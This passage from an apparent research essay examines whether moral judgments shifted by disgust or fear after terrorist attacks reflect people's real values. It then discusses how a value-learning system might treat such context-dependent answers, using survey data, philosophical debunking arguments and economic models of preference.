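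Results from France vary between studies. In the pooled data, the November 2015 attacks in Paris had one of the larger effects, with a $d$ above 0.2. Yet Bruno Castanho Silva compared survey answers from before and after the same attacks and found almost no change in political attitudes. Pavlos Vasilopoulos and colleagues linked support for the French far right after the attacks to anger rather than fear, which fits Schwarz's point that the two emotions carry different information. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) conclude in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* that much of the European evidence for a rise in institutional trust came from unusual cases, such as the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris in January 2015.

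Studies that cover many European attacks at once mostly find little effect. *Terrorism and political attitudes* (Peri, Rees and Smith, 2023) compared answers to the European Social Survey shortly before and after fatal attacks. At the national level, it found little sign that attacks changed people's political orientation or views on immigration, but trust in parliament and satisfaction with the government rose in the regions where the attacks took place.

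The most precise results come from two later attacks at London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019. Both happened during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their opinions with the parties' positions. Germann and colleagues compared people who used it in the three days before each attack with those who used it in the three days after. Such short periods leave little time for other events to affect the comparison.

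| Attitude | $d$ after the 2017 attack | $d$ after the 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Support for tougher security measures | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Opposition to immigration | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Feeling English | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Feeling British | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The largest change was in support for security measures, such as letting the security services monitor internet use. As with handwashing in 2020, this may reflect a change in beliefs about the facts. Someone who values privacy as much as ever may accept more surveillance if they think another attack is likely. The increase in English identity is harder to explain that way, and it is the result closest to the loyalty foundation. It is also small, with a $d$ of 0.08, which means that a randomly chosen person surveyed after the attack would report a stronger English identity than one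 surveyed before it about 52% of the time.

### Who moves

Jost's theory predicts that a threat makes everyone more conservative, while terror management theory predicts that liberals and conservatives each become more committed to their existing views. Paul Nail and colleagues propose instead that a threat makes liberals more like conservatives but has little effect on conservatives, because they feel threatened all the time.

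Support for equality fell on the British left, which is evidence against the idea that threat hardens each side's views. Van de Vyver and colleagues take their results as support for Nail's view, and they cite an experiment in which a threat made liberals more patriotic but left conservatives unchanged. The superhero studies also fit Nail's view, because if conservatives feel more threatened to begin with, imagining safety should affect them more than it affects liberals.

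But in an experiment by Emanuele Castano and colleagues, thinking about death made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative. Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner found that people with authoritarian views reacted to threat more strongly than others, which is nearly the opposite of Nail's prediction.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Terrorism May Make Liberals Think More Like Conservatives* suggests a parallel in the British Parliament, which rejected military action in Syria in 2013 and approved it after the Paris attacks in 2015. The biggest change was among Labour members. This is weak evidence, though, because the first vote concerned the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons and the second concerned Islamic State.

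The London Bridge data are a better test because the samples were much larger and the effects appeared twice. Germann and colleagues found no consistent difference between people of different political orientations. Liberals also did not move towards the binding foundations early in the pandemic, according to *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*. So the most likely pattern after an attack is a small average shift towards security and the nation, with no reliable difference between left and right.

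To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure the same people's moral foundations before and after an attack, and use their political views from before it. No published study seems to have done this with the full questionnaire. Wars and attacks since 2022 have made such studies possible, but only where a panel was already answering moral questions.

### How long the shifts last

Most studies stop too early to show how long the changes last. Only 22 of the 326 studies in Godefroidt's meta-analysis followed people over time. The link between terrorism and hostility to other groups was weaker when researchers measured the two at least a day apart ($r$ = .062) than when they measured them together ($r$ = .143). That could mean the reaction fades, but asking about both in one sitting also tends to make the answers agree.

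*The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* (Turkoglu and Chadefaux, 2022) used surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017. Terrorists choose when and where to strike, so countries with attacks differ from those without. Turkoglu and Chadefaux therefore compared successful attacks with failed ones, reasoning that whether a bomb goes off is largely luck. On the day after a successful attack, people rated their life satisfaction about 0.25 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale. This effect disappeared in less than two weeks, and attitudes to the government and to immigrants didn't change.

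Comparing successful attacks with failed ones can miss some of the effect, because news of a failed attack can frighten people too, and the comparison cancels out any effect the two share. The London Bridge study instead compared attitudes after the attack with those in the days before it. The changes were still about the same size two weeks later, when the data ended.

Fear and anger can last much longer. In the British Election Study's monthly internet surveys, the share of people who thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about 52% to more than 75% in the days after three deadly attacks. After the 2005 London bombings, perceived risk and negative emotions stayed high for at least four months. After two less deadly attacks, at Glasgow airport in 2007 and on the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, they mostly faded within about a month.

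## Whether a judgment made under disgust or fear expresses what a person values

A survey taken after a terrorist attack can measure a shift in attitudes without showing whether anyone's values have changed, or which of a person's answers, the one from before the attack or the one from after, better reflects what that person values.

Ruth, a hypothetical Londoner, rates her support for detaining terrorism suspects without trial at 40 out of 100 in a June survey. In July, bombs go off on the Underground. In August, about as long after the attack as the second survey by Van de Vyver and colleagues, she answers 60. Her change is much larger than the average shift in support for security measures after the London Bridge attacks, but both raise the question of whether answers given under fear express what people value. Such answers can matter in practice. After the real bombings of 2005, the British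 government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge, and Parliament settled on 28.

Philosophers and economists have defended at least five views that apply to Ruth. Her new answer may be an error, or it may be a response to evidence. Each answer may be right for the circumstances in which she gave it. She may have no settled preference. Or the answer that counts may be the one she would give if she were well informed and calm.

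### Debunking a judgment by its cause

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, use "debunk" to mean showing that someone holds a belief for bad reasons. The belief may still be true, but the person should suspend judgment until they have better reasons. Applied to the wallet story, their general form of the argument goes like this:

1. The reader's belief that keeping the cash is wrong rests mainly on disgust at the smell in the room.
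2. Disgust at the smell is a defective basis for that belief, because the smell has nothing to do with keeping the cash.
3. So the reader's belief is unjustified.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, but step 1 is false, because the reader rates the act 70 even without the smell. Kumar and May think step 1 is also false for incidental disgust in general, because such disgust doesn't turn an acceptable act into a wrong one. They make a similar point about the wording and order of questions, citing a meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton in which about 80% of people's moral intuitions stayed the same.

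The best apparent counterexample is Dan, the student council representative whom readers rated more harshly when hypnotised to feel disgust. Even in his case, disgust rarely led to condemnation. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, examined an unpublished draft of the study. Only about a fifth of the disgusted readers had rated Dan above 15 out of 100, where higher ratings were harsher, and only two had rated him above 65.

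May's reply protects most moral beliefs, but a value learner needs more than the belief that keeping the cash is wrong. It also needs to know how much the reader minds, and a narrower argument applies to that:

1. The reader gives a rating of 75 with the smell and would have given 70 without it.
2. The smell has no bearing on how much the reader minds dishonesty.
3. So the extra five points are not evidence of how much the reader minds dishonesty.

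This argument works however small the effect is, but it depends on how the smell affects the judgment. Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, argues that an irrelevant influence undermines a judgment only if it works through certain mechanisms. Suppose the smell makes a drowsy reader more alert, and the reader then notices that the wallet also held a pensioner's rent money. The smell is still irrelevant to the act, but the higher rating comes from reading the story properly.

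Judgments are harder to debunk when the disgust is at the act itself. Suppose a reader rates the man urinating in the swimming pool 50, and 20 of those points come from queasiness. Queasiness accounts for a large part of that judgment, which makes step 1 of the original argument more plausible. But step 2 becomes less plausible, because the reader is queasy about what the man did, and fouling water that other people swim in may well be a reason to condemn him. Influences on moral judgment are seldom both major and clearly irrelevant, a trade-off that Kumar and May call the debunker's dilemma.

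Ruth's case has the same difficulty. A bombing has some bearing on how dangerous terrorism suspects are, so pointing to the bombing doesn't debunk her new answer. A critic would have to show that something else influenced it. If Ruth had also become harsher on shoplifters, for example, general fear or anger would be a likely explanation.

### The wisdom of repugnance

Some philosophers go further and treat disgust as a source of moral knowledge. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning partly because people find it repugnant. He wrote that repugnance is, in some cases, "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". On this view, people can recognise some grave wrongs before they can explain them, so their revulsion is evidence even without an explanation.

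The legal scholar Dan Kahan made a similar argument about a man who committed a sadistic murder and later asked a court to return his property, including pornography and a photograph of the victim. The court refused on grounds of decency. Kahan thinks almost everyone will find the refusal correct, and that only disgust can explain this.

Kumar and May discuss a less gruesome case, in which Julie and Mark, who are adult siblings, have sex once, use protection and come to no harm. People who condemn them often struggle to say why. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that the aversion reflects what people have learned about the harm incest usually does, and that Julie and Mark escaped that harm by luck. If so, the aversion contains information about incest, although it may mislead in this unusual case.

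The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in 2004 that societies have repeatedly directed disgust at groups such as Jews, women and gay men, so the law shouldn't rely on it. Daniel Kelly added in 2011 that disgust evolved to help people avoid infection and errs on the side of caution, so it produces many false alarms. He concluded that disgust should play no part in deciding whether an act is wrong.

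Frequent false alarms don't quite establish that conclusion. Suppose disgust accompanies 90% of seriously wrong acts and 45% of harmless ones. If an act is equally likely to be seriously wrong or harmless, feeling disgusted by it raises the chance that it is wrong from 50% to 67%. But if disgust also accompanies 90% of harmless acts that are unfamiliar, it doesn't help in judging unfamiliar acts. Cloning was unfamiliar in 1997, so Kelly's objection is strongest where Kass most wanted to rely on disgust.

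Disgust might become a better guide with experience. Kumar and May think that people's disgust adjusts through learning, but Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable* gives some reason for doubt. It describes medical students who, after months of dissection, felt less disgust at touching cold bodies in the laboratory but as much as before at touching the warm bodies of people who had recently died.

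The philosopher Alexandra Plakias criticises both the advocates and the sceptics of moral disgust. She argues that the advocates' best examples, such as grisly killings, are physically revolting, so people may be reacting to the gore rather than the wrong. The sceptics' historical objection, she says, would also apply to anger and guilt, which have led people to do terrible things too. In 2013 Plakias defended moral disgust by arguing that bad behaviour spreads by imitation, so disgust could protect people against social contagion much as it protects them against germs. Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, rejects this analogy but thinks that disgust could still provide evidence of wrongdoing as a rule of thumb.

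More recently, Plakias has argued that disgust can be a fitting response to wrongdoing without being evidence of it. A dirty cloth disgusts people because they already think it is dirty; they don't infer the dirt from their disgust. Similarly, someone who has already recognised an act as cheating may feel disgusted by it, and showing that disgust discourages others from copying the cheat. Kumar's *Foul Behavior* also defends disgust as a fitting response to cheating, dishonesty and exploitation.

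If Plakias is right about the order of events, disgust at an act can be good evidence of what a person values even if it is poor evidence that the act is wrong. Someone who feels sick on hearing that a carer stole from a patient probably cares about honesty or the patient. But people can reject their own disgust. *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable* recommends that someone disgusted by a minority group adopt a rule such as "If I see them, I'll relax and be friendly". Someone who follows this rule is trying to keep disgust from affecting how they treat people, so a system that counted the disgust as one of their values would be wrong about them.

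May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, argues that critics such as Nussbaum and Kelly concede too much, because disgust has little influence on moral judgment. The later ginger studies suggest a modest exception for mild purity violations.

Fear can carry information too, and Ruth's fear after the bombing is a response to a real event. But she already knows about the bombing from the news, so her fear adds evidence only if she has noticed something she can't put into words. It doesn't indicate how many of the suspects are innocent.

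### Two answers that are both right

Ruth may not have made a mistake in either June or August. Suppose she has always thought that one bombing does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful detentions. She believes that detention without trial would prevent one attack in 20 and lock up 100 innocent people a year. In June she expects one attack a year, so she thinks the policy would prevent as much harm as 50 wrongful detentions (a twentieth of 1,000) but cause 100, and she opposes it. In August she expects three attacks a year, so the harm prevented rises to the equivalent of 150 wrongful detentions, and she supports the policy. She gives liberty and safety the same relative importance in both months.

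The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out in *The precision fallacy* (2026) that some apparent changes of context are really changes in the options. A restaurant's decor may improve the experience of a meal, so a diner who chooses differently in a prettier restaurant isn't being inconsistent. Likewise, detention without trial is a different option when people expect three attacks than when they expect one.

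A stronger version of this view holds that how much security matters can itself change. Fear makes people miserable, and a policy that reassures them relieves some of that misery. Ruth might then be right to support detention more strongly in August, even if the number of expected attacks is the same.

But this reasoning can excuse almost any shift in judgment. For example, someone could say that dishonesty matters more in rooms that stink. An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen suggests where to draw a line. They asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungry, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. It makes sense to choose a snack based on how hungry you will be when it arrives, but not on how hungry you are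 when you fill in the form.

By the same reasoning, Ruth should consider how dangerous things will be while the policy is in force, not how frightened she is when she answers the survey. A brief danger might justify a temporary power but not a permanent law. The bombing may also have revealed a danger that already existed. In that case, her August answer would also have been right in June, but she didn't know enough then to give it.

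### No settled preference to find

The arithmetic above gives Ruth an exact exchange rate between bombings and wrongful detentions, but few people have one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. In their experiments in the early 1970s, many people chose the safer of two bets but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one.

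*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses similar cases to criticise a common approach in economics called preference purification. When someone's choices depend on irrelevant features of the situation, many economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

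In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes isn't a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Even perfect reasoning might not settle what a person values. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then suppose that he has unlimited powers of reasoning and self-control, and knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be. He may still find neither better overall, in which case he makes no error by taking whichever is in front. They argue that purifying preferences of error assumes an "inner rational agent" with a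 complete set of preferences, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) defends purification without such an agent by appealing to a structural idea of rationality, roughly that a person's attitudes should fit together. But Thoma argues that coherence may not be enough to settle what a person prefers. Someone might prefer a small flat near work after an annoying commute, and a large flat near the countryside after seeing pictures of nature. Rationality may require them to settle on one, but neither rationality nor their existing desires need determine which. Thoma argues that it is a fallacy to infer that people already have precise preferences to measure from the fact that they ought to have them.

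If Ruth cares about both liberty and safety but has never decided how to trade them off, her two answers may reflect two ways of doing so. Showing that fear influenced her August answer wouldn't show that 40 is her true level of support.

The wallet case is different if Schwarz's theory is right, because mistaking the source of a feeling is an error no matter what the reader values. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are uncontroversial mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for an identical energy supply. Their argument is strongest in cases like the mug, where nobody has a false belief.

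People's values also seem more stable than a pure construction view would suggest, judging by the surveys that followed the same Americans and Australians over time. More plausibly, people's attitudes limit their judgments to a range. Ruth's attitudes may leave open whether her support is 40 or 60 but rule out 5 and 95.

### What Ruth would think if informed and calm

Several philosophers have proposed ways to correct people's desires without replacing them with someone else's. In 1979 Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, less informed self to want. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that what is desirable is what people would want if their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would, among other things, be free of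 ignorance and error and have coherent desires.

This approach fits how people already reflect. According to *On the limits of idealized values*, people often ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or if some emotion weren't blinding them. For Ruth, the relevant answer would be the one she'd give if she knew how many plots and wrongful detentions there really were and was no longer afraid.

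But being informed and being calm can conflict. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith endorses Bernard Williams's point that people are open to criticism if they lack a desire they would have after vividly imagining what something is like. To be informed in this sense, Ruth would have to imagine being on a train when a bomb goes off, and also being innocent and spending weeks in a cell. Hardly anyone could do that and stay calm. Someone who knows both only as statistics may be calm because they don't grasp what either is like.

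Calm isn't a neutral state from which to judge the others either. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that people who weren't tired underestimated how much states such as tiredness had influenced behaviour, including their own. Calm people can also underestimate danger. Those who live beside a river that hasn't flooded in their lifetime may feel safe, and fear after a flood may make their judgments more accurate.

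Somebody therefore has to decide which state to trust. If researchers decide, the result partly reflects their own values. If Ruth decides, her answer may depend on when we ask. In June she might say that fear makes people cruel, and in August that comfort makes them complacent. It would be safer to use only the corrections she accepts both times, such as basing her judgment on accurate figures.

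Even then, careful reflection may not lead to a single answer. Smith originally argued that ideal reasoners would share the same basic desires, but now concedes that the argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each consider the other's premises as carefully as possible. One remains a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, and the other a contractualist, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We can't say which of them started from bad premises without assuming an answer to the question they are debating. Smith now hopes to show from the nature of agency that ideal reasoners would agree. If that fails too, even one person could reach different conclusions depending on whether she began reflecting in June or in August.

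### Four tests

Four tests can help decide which view fits a particular case. The first is whether the cause of the change is relevant to the judgment. If a bad smell changes a rating by making the reader queasy, the change is not evidence of the reader's values. If a bombing changes someone's support for detention, part of the change may be legitimate. Researchers can look for the part that isn't by checking whether the person has also become harsher on unrelated wrongs.

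Researchers can also check whether the person's belief about the danger is accurate. They might ask Ruth how many attacks she expects and then give her the best available estimate. If that estimate is one a year rather than three, then by the earlier arithmetic she should oppose detention again. If she still answers 60, the mistaken belief probably wasn't the reason for her change. They also need to give her accurate figures on wrongful detentions, since correcting only her mistakes about attacks would bias the result.

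How long a shift in moral judgment lasts is weak evidence by itself of whether it reflects a person's values, because some prejudices last a lifetime and a good response to a brief danger should end soon after the danger does. Duration is useful mainly when compared with how long the danger lasts. A shift that disappears in two weeks while the risk stays high looks like shock, while one that continues for years after the risk has gone looks like a habit or a real change in values.

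The last test is whether the person endorses the judgment after learning what influenced it. Telling someone about the influence differs from ordinary persuasion, according to *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, because it challenges a belief by explaining how the person came to hold it. A reader who learns about the smell might disown the extra five points, while someone who learns that disgust contributes to their horror of incest might not change their mind. People can overcorrect when they first hear of an influence, so researchers should ask again later. They should also ask Ruth again when she is no longer afraid, because fear may affect whether she endorses her judgment.

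| Results of the tests | Most plausible interpretation |
|---|---|
| The cause is irrelevant, and the person disowns its influence | The shift is an error |
| The cause is relevant, but the person overestimates the danger and changes their answer when corrected | Their values are the same, but they had the facts wrong |
| The cause is relevant, the belief is accurate, the shift lasts as long as the danger, and the person endorses it | Both answers are right for their circumstances |
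| The person endorses different answers in different states, although the facts are the same | They have no settled preference, or only a range |
| The cause is irrelevant, but the person still endorses the new answer years later | Their values may really have changed |

The last case can arise because people sometimes find good reasons for a view they first adopted by accident. Someone might give up meat after a nauseating visit to a butcher's shop, then read about factory farms and remain a vegetarian for 30 years because of how animals suffer. Concern for animals would by then be one of that person's values, even though the smell in the shop was no argument against eating meat.

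## How a value learner can treat judgments that depend on context

To work out which of Ruth's answers better reflects her values, somebody would have to interview her more than once, correct her figures and wait for her fear to pass. But Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) report in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that developers who build AI tools from people's moral choices almost always survey each person only once. With only one answer from Ruth, a system can't distinguish her values from how she felt that week or from inconsistency.

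### How often people change their answers anyway

People change many of their moral answers within days, even when nobody has tried to disgust or frighten them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

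Almost half of the ratings (49%) had changed, by about two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse, and these ratings changed by an average of 3.6 points. More than half of the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

Most of the participants who changed their ratings probably didn't do so because they had thought the matter over. If they had changed their minds for good reasons, their new answers should have lasted. But when 241 of the participants returned for a third round, those who had already changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing a dilemma had changed their mind, and they accounted for only about a sixth of the changes.

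People don't seem to give steadier answers to other moral questions than to unusual dilemmas about killing one to save five. The correlation between the first and second ratings was .66. For the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study with retest correlations between .68 and .82 and another with correlations between .46 and .75. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas directly with questionnaire items and found them about equally stable.

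The lower retest correlations slightly weaken the study that found no change in Americans' foundation scores early in the pandemic. If the correlation was .6, the study's sample of 237 was large enough to reliably detect only a change of about $d$ = 0.16 or more, rather than 0.12 to 0.14. The purity result is weakened least, because purity was the most stable score in both retest studies.

Over longer periods the evidence is disputed. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, followed the same people over time and found that their foundation scores varied a good deal, in ways that had little to do with changes in their politics. According to a reply on the website of Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, the first survey measured the foundations too poorly to show anything about stability. Poor measurement could make the scores look much less stable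 than the concerns they measure. If people's actual concern for purity correlated at .80 between two surveys, but the first questionnaire had a reliability of .50 and the second .70, the scores would correlate at only $.80 \times \sqrt{.50 \times .70} \approx .47$. Psychologists care whether the person or the questionnaire is unstable, but either one makes a single score a poor guide for a system that has only the scores.

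Boerstler and colleagues studied a decision closer to those developers want to automate. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

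In the larger of the two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants made the same choice about 99% of the time when one patient was clearly the better candidate. For three controversial pairs of patients, they made their usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time. Judging by how much people varied, two answers from the same person about the same controversial pair would differ roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 gave consistent answers on every pair.

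People wavered mostly on close calls. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about a patient, then used those weights to give both patients a priority score. The closer the two scores, the less stable the choice. People also took longer when they went against their usual answer, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. This instability is awkward for a value learner, because close calls also give the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

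The researchers then trained a separate statistical model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method. Models trained on an artificial participant who always followed the same rule agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of that disagreement could be due to training each model on so few choices. The samples were also small, and no participant had to live with the decision.

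These everyday changes are large compared with the effects of most cues. Suppose the retest correlation of .66 also applied to wrongness ratings with a standard deviation of 14. The difference between a person's two ratings would then have a standard deviation of

$$14 \times \sqrt{2(1-.66)} \approx 11.5$$

points, whereas the pooled effect of incidental disgust is about 1.5 points. Even Ruth's move from 40 to 60 might mean little. If ratings of detention behave in the same way, about 8% of people would move by at least 20 points in a week without any bombing.

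### Three ways to read a cue effect

A simple model separates the parts of a judgment:

$$J = V + \beta C + \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the rating a person gives, $V$ is the person's stable value, and $\varepsilon$ is random error, which is as likely to raise a rating as to lower it. $C$ is 1 if a cue such as a smell or a recent attack is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\beta$ is the cue's effect. For the wallet story, $V$ is 70 and $\beta$ is 5. For Ruth, $V$ is 40 and $\beta$ is 20 if we ignore random error.

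Suppose a system has both of Ruth's answers and must predict what she would want from a detention law next year. It could treat the term $\beta C$ as more random noise and average the two answers, which gives 50. It could treat the term as a systematic bias and subtract it, which gives 40. Or it could treat the term as part of a value that depends on the state of the world, and predict 60 if the danger is likely to last until next year and 40 if it isn't.

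The readings correspond roughly to the philosophical positions on whether Ruth's fear was an error or a response to her circumstances. The noise reading is the easiest to adopt by accident, because any system that ignores context adopts it. It is harmless only if cues raise ratings about as often as they lower them. A cue that always pushes ratings in one direction shifts the average by $\beta$ times the share of answers given while it is present. If a tenth of the ratings of the wallet story come from foul-smelling rooms, the average is half a point too high.

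A cue that reaches everyone at once does more damage. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people in the week after an attack, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 14. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{14}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.44$$

so the result looks precise to within about a point. If the attack has raised everybody's rating by 4 points, the average is 4 points above what a calm week would have given. Asking 100,000 people would reduce the standard error to 0.04, but the average would still be 4 points higher. A shift of that size is a $d$ of 0.29, which is more than most attacks produce, but with 1,000 people even a one-point shift is more than twice the standard error.

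Random error is therefore a larger problem than shared shifts for an assistant that learns from one user. Under the same assumptions as before, random error in a single person's rating has a standard deviation of about 8 points, twice the size of the shift after the attack. The assistant would need about 17 ratings from separate occasions to reduce the error to 2 points. A system that learns from a whole population can mostly ignore random error, but it needs to account for what was in the news when people gave their ratings.

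Even an accurate estimate of a cue's average effect is an unreliable correction for one person's judgments, because most experiments don't show how the effect varies between people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the same problem for experiments on question wording in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. If one person in ten shifts upward by 40 points and the other nine don't shift, the average shift is 4 points. Subtracting 4 from everyone's rating then makes nine ratings 4 points too low and leaves the tenth 36 points too high.

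### Keeping only the rankings that hold everywhere

A system might use only the judgments that people make in every setting, so that it doesn't have to decide which setting is the right one. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose such a rule for economists who want to respect people's choices when those choices conflict. Roughly, option $x$ counts as better than $y$ for a person only if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the conditions.

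The same rule applies to rankings of moral wrongs. Suppose a reader rates the wrongness of keeping the cash from the wallet at 70 in a clean room and 75 in a smelly one, eating a dead pet at 68 and 78, and jumping a queue at 30 and 34. The reader rates the first two acts worse than jumping the queue in both rooms, so the system keeps those rankings. Keeping the cash is rated worse than eating the pet in the clean room but less wrong in the smelly one, so the system records no ranking between them. If the smell had added 5 points to every act, all three rankings would have been the same in both rooms, and the system could have kept them without deciding which room's ratings to trust.

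Under this rule, the system learns nothing about how much worse one act is than another, and it has no answer in the cases that people most want settled. For example, Ruth opposes detention one month and supports it the next, so the rule gives no guidance on detention.

Random error makes the rule discard even more rankings. Someone who makes the same choice 86% of the time, as with the controversial kidney pairs, has only a 22% chance of making it ten times out of ten. At 99%, the chance is 90%. A system that took "never" literally would therefore discard most close calls, even in a neutral setting. Bernheim and Rangel define their rule by what a person is willing to choose in each condition, and a few recorded choices are imperfect evidence of that. A developer would have to tolerate some slips, perhaps by keeping any ranking that a person makes at least 90% of the time in every condition,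 though the cutoff would be a judgment call.

Someone also has to decide which conditions to set aside. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. If it wouldn't, it belongs to the option, as a car's colour does because the car is still red if a planner buys it for Ruth. By this test, the danger while a detention law is in force also belongs to the option, but a smell in the room where Ruth fills in the form doesn't. Bernheim and Rangel also say that hunger and passing moods affect how good an option is for someone. As with the office snacks, this makes sense only if the person will still be in that state when they get what they chose.

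Bernheim and Rangel accept that some choices might deserve to be ignored, but they want a strong justification for ignoring each one. In a case much like Ruth's, a person prefers one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation can't distort it, while others would trust the later one because only then does the person fully appreciate what is at stake. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the pattern of choices can't settle that dispute.

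### Learning from the people a cue doesn't move

The rule about rankings needs answers from the same person in several conditions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something about people's preferences when each person has answered in only one condition. They apply their method to pension plans, which employees are more likely to join if enrolment is automatic. The method also suits an experiment on disgust.

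Suppose 50% of people in a neutral room condemn an act, and 58% of a comparable group in a smelly room do. If the smell only ever pushes people towards condemning, everyone who condemns the act in the neutral room would also condemn it in the smelly one. They are 50% of the population. Likewise, the 42% who accept the act despite the smell would accept it in the neutral room too. The remaining 8% would change their answer with the room. Among the people whom the smell doesn't affect, the share who condemn the act is therefore

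$$\frac{50}{50+42} \approx 54\%$$

Nobody had to answer twice, and the developer doesn't need to know which individuals belong to the 8%.

The calculation does not show what those 8% value. The share of the whole population that really regards the act as wrong could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 8% do, to 58%, if all of them do. It is 54% only if the 8% divide in the same way as everyone else, which seems doubtful because a smell is most likely to sway people who were nearly undecided. Some of the 8% may have no settled view, in which case the most anyone could learn is that 54% of the other 92% regard the act as wrong.

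The method relies on four assumptions, and they hold better for smells than for attacks:

- The cue doesn't change what people value. This is reasonable for a stench, but a bombing may give people new reasons.
- Chance decides who meets the cue. An experimenter can arrange this, but an attack affects everyone in a city at the same time.
- People who would give the same answer in both settings are expressing their values. If a prejudice affects answers in both rooms, the method counts it as a value.
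- The cue pushes everyone in the same direction, if it pushes them at all.

The last assumption, that the smell pushes people in only one direction, may be wrong, because some of the disgust experiments hinted that disgust makes certain people more lenient. If the smell can push people both ways, Goldin and Reck's formulas allow the share of the population that really condemns the act to be anything from 8% to 100%. Large numbers of people might be changing their judgments in opposite directions, even though the overall rate only moves from 50% to 58%.

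Goldin and Reck also suggest looking for something that makes people less susceptible to a cue without changing what they value. Telling a random half of the smelly-room group about the smell might do this. If only 53% of the informed half condemned the act, five of the eight doubtful percentage points would be people who accept it once they know about the smell. The share of the population that condemns the act would then lie between 50% and 53%. But some people overcorrect when they notice a smell, and if many did so here, the new range would be too low.

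### Why more behaviour doesn't settle the matter

With enough data on smelly and clean rooms, a system could predict the reader's rating in either. But those ratings alone wouldn't establish whether 70 or 75 reflects how much the reader minds the theft. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

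Any reward function at all can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. All of these explanations fit the ratings of 70 and 75 equally well:

- The reader's value is 70, and the smell adds 5.
- The reader's value is 75, and clean air makes the reader 5 points too lenient.
- How much the reader minds theft really does depend on the smell.
- The reader has no view about theft and gives these ratings automatically.
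- The reader approves of theft and is perfectly bad at saying so.

The last two explanations sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't exclude them, because they are among the simplest. "The reader gives these ratings automatically" takes barely more words than a description of the ratings. The explanation with reversed values is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only puts a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias operates and when.

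To choose among the explanations, a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that observation alone can't supply. People constantly judge that others are acting against their own interests, and they often agree about it, so they must already share some of these assumptions. For a judgment that depends on context, the system could plausibly assume that a cue with no bearing on an act isn't part of anyone's view of the act, that people are usually right when they reject an influence on their judgment, and that values rarely change overnight without new information.

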